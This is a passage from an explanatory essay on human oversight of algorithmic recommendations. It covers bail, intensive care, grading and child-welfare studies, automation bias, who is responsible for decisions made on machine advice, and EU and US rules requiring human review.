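Something like this may have happened in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a policy that began there in June 2011. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The new policy recommended that they not require money bail for release from jail if the rating was low or moderate. The rating method stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant.

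After the change, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases. The policy also required judges to consider the ratings, which could explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendations themselves raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk.

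Albright argues that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging for judges, since some of the blame for a bad release would fall on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation, but Albright didn't measure blame. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted them to do.

Elections provide a second test, because they increase public scrutiny without changing the defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more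 than the public.

### The intensive-care simulation

In Festor and colleagues' simulated intensive care unit, 38 doctors each assessed six patients with no time limit, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

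| | Unsafe recommendation | Safe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for senior help after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

If requests for senior help also count as catching the problem, the doctors caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations. This assumes that the senior doctor would have rejected the dose, which the experiment didn't test.

The unsafe doses were extreme. One was a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using such extreme doses may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A harmful dose closer to normal practice would be harder to spot.

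Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors suggest how they recognised the bad doses. They looked at the AI display more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 960 fixations compared with 700. They did not look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They probably compared the recommended dose with the one they had already chosen, saw that it was far off, and didn't try to find out why.

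The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Because a third of the recommendations in the study were unsafe, about 59% of all stops were still for unsafe doses. If only 1% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 unsafe and 287 safe doses in every 1,000 recommendations, so fewer than 3% of their stops would prevent an unsafe dose. Stopping a safe dose does no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but a hospital that wanted the software to improve on normal practice would lose much of the benefit. The doctors had some reason to be wary, because the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively.

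### Harsh marks from an AI grader

Doctors may fail to override a bad dose because they don't recognise that it is bad. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error easy to see. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for the rest. The teachers then gave their own mark.

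| Fair mark | Average distance from it, mark from a colleague | Average distance from it, mark from AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, so the 5 was too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 2, so the 5 was too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22%, or less than a third of a mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 marks off, so on average the teachers corrected about half of the harsh error whichever label they saw. The amount of obvious error that remained under both labels may be more troubling than the difference between them.

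The label made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient. The interval in that row includes an effect of 0.30, but when Goulas and colleagues analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the difference to people reading strictness in an AI as competence. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, so some may have rated it highly to justify leaving the low mark unchanged. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when it graded harshly.

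Monash Business School also emphasises that younger, more highly qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The AI label had a clear effect only in these groups. But some of the estimates overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

Fear of blame is unlikely to explain the teachers' hesitation, since the student in the survey was imaginary and nobody would hold the teachers responsible for the mark. People can therefore hesitate to override a machine even when overriding it is easy and safe. The effect might be larger or smaller with a real student, whose parents could complain.

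### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analyses a rare test with real cases, which a software fault created in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software also showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the county's records. If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home, the software marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigation.

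Some of the scores were wrong, mostly because the software read certain items in a family's records as zero. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the original and the recalculated scores.

The workers changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, but they didn't follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They also investigated around 30% of cases with the lowest displayed scores. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families decided that more than half of those whose score was too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

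The workers could make these corrections without suspecting a fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still had the right information. A worker who used both would often reach a decision that fitted the correct score. Conditions here favoured human oversight, because the error was in the inputs and the workers could see the true ones. The case doesn't show that they could have spotted a bad forecast based on accurate records. The recalculated score is also a projection, and may have been wrong about some of the children.

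Overrides were only a weak sign that a score was wrong. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 34% of all cases marked as mandatory.

They were also worse at catching scores that were too high. Except in the highest band, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. However, harsh errors aren't always more likely to go uncorrected. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

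### When judges override

The screeners were more likely to override a wrong score than a right one, but this doesn't show that their overrides did more good than harm. Suppose software flags 100 cases and 10 of the flags are wrong. Staff override six of the wrong flags and 27 of the 90 right ones. They are twice as likely to override a flag when it is wrong, yet 27 of their 33 overrides are mistakes.

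Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the net effect of overrides by bail judges in a large American city. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, they could estimate the outcomes that selective labels leave unobserved. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. By this measure, a judge who overrides the algorithm only because they are more lenient does no worse than the algorithm.

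The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

A court could not find this 10% by counting overrides, because the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. They also did so for similar-looking defendants and had similar amounts of experience. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the worse judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. In a survey, the worse judges also said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

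The preemptionist's worry about novel evidence was justified for most of these judges, because they had information that was missing from the file but used it badly. The study covers one city, and its estimates for detained defendants are extrapolated, though the results were similar under several methods and several definitions of misconduct.

The comparison is also easier to interpret than most because the law tells these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Officials elsewhere may care about outcomes that the system doesn't predict. For example, a job centre's software might rank people by their risk of long-term unemployment, while a caseworker wants to give a training place to whoever would benefit most. If the person at the highest risk would gain little from the course, the caseworker would be right to override the ranking, even if every projection were perfect. De-Arteaga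 and colleagues similarly note that the screeners had to consider recent investigations and the county's resources as well as risk.

Angelova and colleagues also review evidence from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires overall. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more. Across these studies, an override is most justified when the system left out a relevant fact or goal, and least justified when it rests on a strong impression left by another case.

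### Selective adherence

Officials can also add prejudice to a decision by following the system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. For instance, a school manager might accept a prediction that a teacher from an ethnic minority will perform badly, but question the same prediction about anyone else.

Overrides can produce unequal treatment even if the recommendations are fair. Suppose a court's software correctly recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same spread of risks. If a judge overrides 20 of the recommendations for Black defendants and 10 of those for white defendants, twice as many Black defendants stay in jail. The overall override rate of 15% doesn't show this difference.

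Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, which found that judges there overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the ratings more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention.

In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides made racial gaps worse. After the tool arrived, the share of reports that led to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases whose recalculated scores called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose for both groups. The study also found no clear link between overrides and poverty in the family's neighbourhood. But these results are averages over many workers and could hide opposite biases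 in individuals.

An organisation can look for selective adherence by comparing override rates between groups with the same score. A difference doesn't prove prejudice, because if the software overstates the risk for one group, staff who override more of that group's high scores may be correcting an injustice. To tell the two apart, the organisation needs data on outcomes as well as override rates, but its decisions may prevent it from observing those outcomes.

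### Dissent in groups

Colleagues can make an override easier or harder. In the intensive-care simulation, each doctor decided whether to stop one of the unsafe doses, and then a nurse, played by a researcher, made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their decision, and they switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 38 doctors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. The doctors had also just stated their decision, which makes people less likely to change it, and the pressure came from someone who usually has less authority over prescriptions than they do. A consultant urging a junior doctor to accept the dose might well have had more success, but the experiment didn't test that.

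In theory, a group should catch more errors than one person, but only if people who notice an error speak up. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a bad recommendation, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will. If each person who notices it stays silent half the time, the chance that anyone raises the problem falls to 39%.

Silence can also mislead colleagues who have doubts of their own. In the infection example, the system is right 90% of the time and each doctor 70%, with independent errors. The system finds no infection and the first doctor agrees, but the second privately thinks there is one. If the first doctor reached that answer independently, the two doctors' opinions cancel out and the system still has a 90% chance of being right. If the first doctor simply went along with the system, the agreement adds no information and the chance is only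 79%.

The second doctor takes the agreement at face value, puts the chance of infection at 10%, below the 17% threshold, and withholds antibiotics. The true figure is 21%. The second doctor reasoned correctly, and the mistake comes entirely from the first doctor deferring to the system without saying so. If a third doctor then hears that both colleagues agree with the system, the case against infection will look even stronger.

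A ward can reduce this problem by asking everyone to write down an answer before they see the system's output or hear each other's views. The most senior person can also speak last. These steps matter most when nobody can check the answer, because no later test result will show that people agreed without judging for themselves.

### Supports for overrides and dissent

**Second opinions.** In the simulation, junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%). Juniors were less likely to stop an unsafe dose themselves, though the difference could be due to chance. If asking for help counts as catching the dose, juniors caught 94% of the unsafe doses and seniors 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only if they can reach a senior colleague.

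This need not create much extra work. Doctors wanted a second opinion on 40% of patients before seeing any recommendation, compared with 57% after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one. A call is less useful if the junior doctor begins by reading out the recommended dose, because the senior colleague may then anchor on it too.

**Approval for overrides.** Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to close a mandatory case without an investigation. This might discourage overrides, because asking takes time and may be embarrassing, or encourage them, because a supervisor who approves one shares the blame. Workers still closed about a third of the mandatory cases this way. Among cases whose recalculated scores called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The study can't separate the effect of the approval rule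 from that of the score.

The rule also applied in only one direction, since workers could investigate a low-scoring case without asking anyone. That makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit, but it makes inflated scores harder to correct than scores that are too low.

**Logged disagreement.** None of these studies tested whether recording disagreements improves decisions, so the case for a log rests mainly on what it could reveal. The screeners in Allegheny County corrected many individual cases but apparently didn't discover the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the screen had shown the information that went into each score.

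A log might also have helped. Suppose staff usually override 34% of mandatory flags, but 43% in one type of case affected by a fault. By the formula used earlier for death rates, a manager would need about 180 cases of that type to notice the difference reliably. A busy hotline could collect that many, but a small office might take years. Recording a reason for each override would speed this up, since ten workers who all write "earlier referrals missing from score" would give their manager a possible cause to check.

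If only overrides require paperwork, officials may accept recommendations they think are probably wrong. Suppose a wrong override and a wrong acceptance each bring an official 10 units of blame, and the form takes 2 units of effort. The official then has reason to override only when more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong, instead of 50%. An organisation can avoid this by asking for a reason either way, or by asking everyone to give their own answer before they see the recommendation.

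**Protected overrides.** An organisation can promise not to punish staff for a reasonable override that turns out badly. This lowers $b_o$, which lowers the threshold for overriding. Protecting every override completely would be a mistake, because the threshold would fall to zero and a self-protecting official would override on the slightest doubt. Most of the bail judges would have made better decisions if they had overridden less often.

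It would be better to match blame to harm. If missing an infection is five times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, a doctor who wrongly accepts "no infection" should face about five times as much criticism as one who wrongly overrides it. The doctor's threshold is then 17%, the same as the patient's. Reviewers would also have to judge the decision by what the doctor could have known at the time, because otherwise blame would depend on luck.

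Angelova and colleagues conclude that one oversight policy may not suit every judge, because the best judges improve on the algorithm but most do not. A court might therefore want to give more freedom to judges with good records. But it would need well over a thousand released defendants per judge to reliably detect a shortfall of 2.4 percentage points, even if it knew exactly how the algorithm would have performed.

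Training may help people who do not want to wait for a record. Megalokonomou's team is developing a course to show teachers when and how their judgement of AI output is likely to go wrong. The teachers' results suggest that the course should include practice in changing a mark, because the fair mark was already easy to work out.

Protecting dissent is separate from protecting overrides, and probably less risky. In a hospital, an unjustified override can harm a patient, while an unjustified objection mostly takes up colleagues' time, so the hospital can let any nurse question a dose without letting every nurse change it.

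## Who answers for a decision made on machine advice

People usually blame someone for a bad decision only if that person could have known better and could have acted otherwise. A doctor who gives the recommended dose of a vasopressor is free to give a different one. But if nobody could have found out in time that the dose was wrong, it is hard to say the doctor should have known.

Some mistakes made on machine advice don't raise this difficulty. In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota because facial recognition software had picked out her photograph. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) recounts that she had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges.

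Each organisation involved could blame another. The software's maker said that trained officers had to corroborate any match independently. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI. But a careful investigator clearly should have found out where Lipps had been.

No such check exists for the sepsis dose. The doctor may still be at fault for overlooking the leaking valve, or for using software on a child when its developers had tested it only on adults. If the doctor did everything a careful colleague would have done and the dose still harmed the patient, it is much less clear who should answer for the harm.

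### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. An operating manual transfers control to the operator by setting out what the machine will do.

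Learning machines upset this division, because their behaviour depends on what they learn in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner didn't choose it. In Matthias's view, nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks society must either accept the gap or give up learning machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

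The argument is weaker for software that stops learning before a hospital installs it. Its developers still can't predict every dose, but they can estimate how often it will be wrong. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies, which its developers designed to miss as few cancers as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. He concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms because he did the best that anyone could. But someone decided how many false alarms were acceptable for each cancer found, and a patient wrongly told that she has cancer can reasonably ask that person to defend the decision.

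A harmed patient may also want compensation, which doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. A compensation fund could pay patients harmed by a reasonable decision, but it could not explain what happened to them or make the hospital change its software.

Most of the machines Matthias discusses act without human approval. He rejects having an expert verify each result from a biopsy program, because the program was meant for places that have no expert. An advisory system, by contrast, always has a user with the formal power to decide, so people may blame that user even when the user had little control.

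### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its human operator can bear the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, which let cooling water drain away. The backup supply didn't work because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier.

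The operators had no display showing the closed valve or the level of the cooling water. They had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

| Group | What they contributed |
|---|---|
| Designers | A control room that didn't show operators the information they needed |
| Plant managers | Kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and had workers cut corners when testing valves |
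| Regulators | Lax oversight of valve maintenance |
| Maintenance workers | Left a valve closed and cut off the water |
| Operators | Switched off the backup pumps |

Early news reports focused on human error, mostly by the operators. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also said that the accident would have been minor without "human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they got far more of the blame than their limited control justified.

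A 2018 car accident in Arizona shows how hard such cases can be to judge. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. According to Avery (2022), the software handed control to the safety driver at the last second, although decades of research show that people perform poorly in that role. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was plainly at fault, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency the job encourages. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge the company.

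A hospital could create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. It might buy software that recommends doses for sepsis patients, give doctors so many patients that they have no time to question the doses, and require a doctor's signature on every one. After a death, the signature would be the easiest evidence for an investigator to find, and the doctor could take the blame.

### Responsibility before the decision

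One reply to Matthias is that the people who designed a machine, bought it and decided how others would use it are responsible for its mistakes. This reply is especially strong for uncheckable projections. The doctor sees one dose and can't tell whether it is right, but the hospital's managers are choosing software for thousands of patients, so they can use its track record. If they expect 1% of its recommendations to be unsafe and it advises on 10,000 patients a year, they can foresee about 100 unsafe recommendations, though not which ones. They also have months to decide and can refuse to buy it.

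*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes an "oversight fallacy", in which a public agency holds the person who reviews the output accountable, although others settled the important questions when they chose the system's goals and data. Some of these choices are political. A child-welfare agency has to decide how many needless investigations it will accept to find one more child in danger. A call screener can't settle that question one family at a time, but elected officials can be asked to defend their answer.

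Allegheny County's screeners often departed from their screening tool's score and corrected some of its errors, so Santoro overstates the tool's influence by listing it among systems that function as "delegated authority". The screeners therefore shared responsibility for their decisions with the officials who introduced the tool.

Tracing responsibility back can also leave each person with only a small share of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as technology grows more complex and more people share the work. The developer can say that the hospital chose the wrong alert threshold, and the hospital can say that the developer's test results were misleading. One remedy is to make a named person approve the software for a stated group of patients and record the evidence for that decision. Investigators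 would then know whom to ask, and could judge the approval by what that person knew at the time.

### Negligence and deference

How a user came to follow a wrong recommendation matters even when others share the responsibility. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user never looks at available evidence that contradicts the system, from strong automation bias, in which the user considers that evidence and follows the system anyway.

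Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as a form of negligence when the stakes are high. A doctor who accepts a recommended dose without opening the blood results has failed to take reasonable care. But evidence counts as available only if someone with the right training could recognise the contradiction without an unreasonable amount of work. This protects people who have no time to check. The paper discusses reports that Israeli analysts spent only seconds approving targets suggested by a system called Lavender during the war in Gaza. If the analysts had no time to verify the targets, Jovchevski and colleagues would call the resulting errors wrongful use or misuse of the system rather than automation bias, which suggests that responsibility lies with the people who decided how it would operate.

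Strong automation bias is harder to identify, because following a system against one's own judgement can be rational. In the infection example, the system was right in 79% of its disagreements with the doctor. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts used AI assistance to make 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 67 cases, the experts gave up their own assessment for a different one from the AI. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse.

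Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful changes as strong automation bias. This judges each decision by its result, although the experts didn't know in advance which changes would help. The totals suggest the experts should have kept their own answers slightly more often, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance.

The case is clearer if the user knows a specific reason to doubt the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The software rates the applicant as high risk, and the officer knows that its data contain too few people with this kind of income. The officer follows the rating anyway because the software has usually been right. This is a mistake even if the officer has little confidence in their own first judgement, because the software's general record is weak evidence of its accuracy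 for such applicants, a problem Lange would call a domain mismatch.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that deferring to a system undermines the reason for having a human decide. The person affected by a decision is owed reasons that concern their own case, and "the system is usually right" isn't one. They think an error by a human who defers can be morally worse than the same error by a system that openly acts alone.

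This seems too demanding for the sepsis dose. Sometimes the system's track record is the best reason anyone has, and a patient would presumably prefer a more accurate dose to a more personal explanation. The doctor can still explain the decision by saying, for example, that the software had been tested on similar patients, the blood results were up to date, and nothing at the bedside suggested an exception. A doctor who can say this has taken responsibility for the decision, even without verifying the dose.

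Some people follow machine advice they distrust because doing so protects them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because it made their decisions less risky for them personally. They also describe American doctors who hesitate to depart from NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, because they may be flagged as overprescribers if they do. Training these users to be more sceptical would achieve little, since they already doubt the tools.

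### Whether accountability changes behaviour

People might check more carefully if they have to answer for a decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using the kind of simulated flight task described earlier. Some participants had to account for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and some for a narrower part of the task, such as tracking the target. Others were not accountable for anything.

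People held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but holding people accountable for tracking didn't have this effect. People seem to have paid attention to whatever they expected to have to explain, so a hospital that questions doctors only about how fast they clear alerts may get faster decisions without getting doctors to check more.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* later reported a similar result. In its experiment, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

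Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference to their performance, although those who already felt accountable double-checked more. Pilots may be so used to answering for their actions that one more demand from a researcher adds little. Those who felt accountable may also simply have been more careful people.

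Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough either. BrainFacts describes a hiring experiment, apparently the one in Kupfer and Prassl's *Check the box!* (2023), in which emphasising users' responsibility for the final decision didn't help. Showing them several separate ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did help. The result may differ from that of the flight task because nobody in the hiring experiment had to explain a decision to anyone.

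There is little evidence on accountability in people's work with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments and added a small one. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their individual scores. But they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is unclear whether accountability caused the other differences.

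People with something at stake may also behave differently from the participants in most experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers, who had little reason to check carefully. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts doing tasks from their own field, so the difference may be due to expertise rather than incentives.

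Accountability can backfire if people know what their superiors want to hear. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people sometimes cope with accountability by adopting their audience's views. He recommends telling people, before they make a decision, that they will have to explain it, without revealing the audience's views. A junior doctor who must explain every override to the consultant who bought the software can probably guess the consultant's view, and may well learn to stop overriding.

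It also matters whether people are accountable for their reasoning or for the result. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, those accountable for results became more accurate than those accountable for how they reasoned. But the forecasters got the answers in time to learn from them. A hospital can hold people accountable only for their reasoning when nobody will ever know whether the dose was right.

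### How mock jurors judge doctors

Doctors also have to consider how a jury might judge them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave standard care instead got no similar advantage.

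In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives approximate results for the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
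| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alerts are false alarms | 49% |

Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 50% and 56% could be due to chance. Disagreeing with a correct alert made the radiologist's position much worse. The lung cancer results followed a similar pattern, although information about false alarms seemed to make less difference there.

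Given these results, a radiologist has an incentive to accept alerts that are probably false. Suppose ignoring a correct alert would bring 73 units of blame and accepting a false one would bring 10, mainly for an unnecessary scan. By the blame threshold given earlier, a radiologist who cares only about blame should dismiss an alert only when more than 88% sure that it is false. If jurors would learn that half of all alerts are false, the 73 units might fall to 49, but the threshold would still be 83%.

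Some caution is reasonable, because missing a bleed does more harm than an extra scan. But the AI's alert makes jurors less forgiving even when the radiologist had good reason to dismiss it. Participants in these studies read short summaries and answered alone. A real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates, so the effect in court could be much larger or smaller.

### The legal demand for human review

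European law has tried to prevent machines from making important decisions alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

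The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to meet Article 22's duties.

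The court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score to meet its test. A high rate of agreement between loan officers and the score wouldn't prove strong reliance, since the officers may reach many of the same decisions alone. It would be better to compare their decisions with and without the score, but lenders rarely have that information unless they record what their staff would have decided alone.

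Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

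Warning people about automation bias and AI errors has had mixed results, so making reviewers aware of these problems is a modest goal. The requirement to give reviewers authority may matter more, because without that authority they can't act on their doubts.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems through amendments that took effect in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

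### The dispute over Homeland Security

Human review can also determine whether strict rules apply. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include assessing the system's effects, training staff adequately, and giving affected people a chance to appeal.

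*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) criticises how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applies this definition. The budget office presumes that certain uses are high-impact. DHS exempted several tools from that category because its staff did not fully rely on their outputs. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it.

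One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower on the border that detects movement, classifies whether it comes from a person, and alerts agents. DHS says the system "merely alerts" agents to things it has learned to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go and whom they meet.

An output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Agents who answer a tower's alert can see whether it detected a person or a cow. But they can't review the choice to send them there rather than somewhere else, and they never see what the tower didn't flag.

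DHS's reasoning also applies the wrong test, because an output can be the main reason for a decision even if staff don't rely on it completely. That is why the European court asked whether the bank drew strongly on the score. If any human involvement is enough for an exemption, an agency can easily avoid the safeguards by having staff approve outputs without meaningful review. The AI Act could face a similar problem because it exempts some otherwise high-risk systems if they don't materially influence decisions, although this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals.

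### Whether to keep human review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies can make a flawed system seem acceptable and help it get approved, because officials can answer every objection by saying that a human makes the final decision. On his account, the agency and the vendor can then blame that human when something goes wrong, which makes the human a moral crumple zone.

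Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review these justifications and approve or reject them.

There are still good reasons to keep a person involved. The screeners in Allegheny County caught errors that the software could not have noticed, and a doctor can see when a patient's condition differs from the record. People affected by a decision also need to be able to talk to someone with the power to change it. Lipps, for example, could have shown an investigator who was willing to listen that she was in Tennessee.

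Some reviewers make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode the algorithm. Removing the judges might reduce misconduct by released defendants, but it would also remove the person a defendant can address. A court could keep the judge and allow overrides only for reasons the algorithm can't take into account, if it tests whether this improves decisions.

Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right whether or not one shares his pessimism. It means an agency shouldn't get lighter regulation merely for employing a reviewer, but it isn't an argument against human review where review works.

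### Evidence that review works

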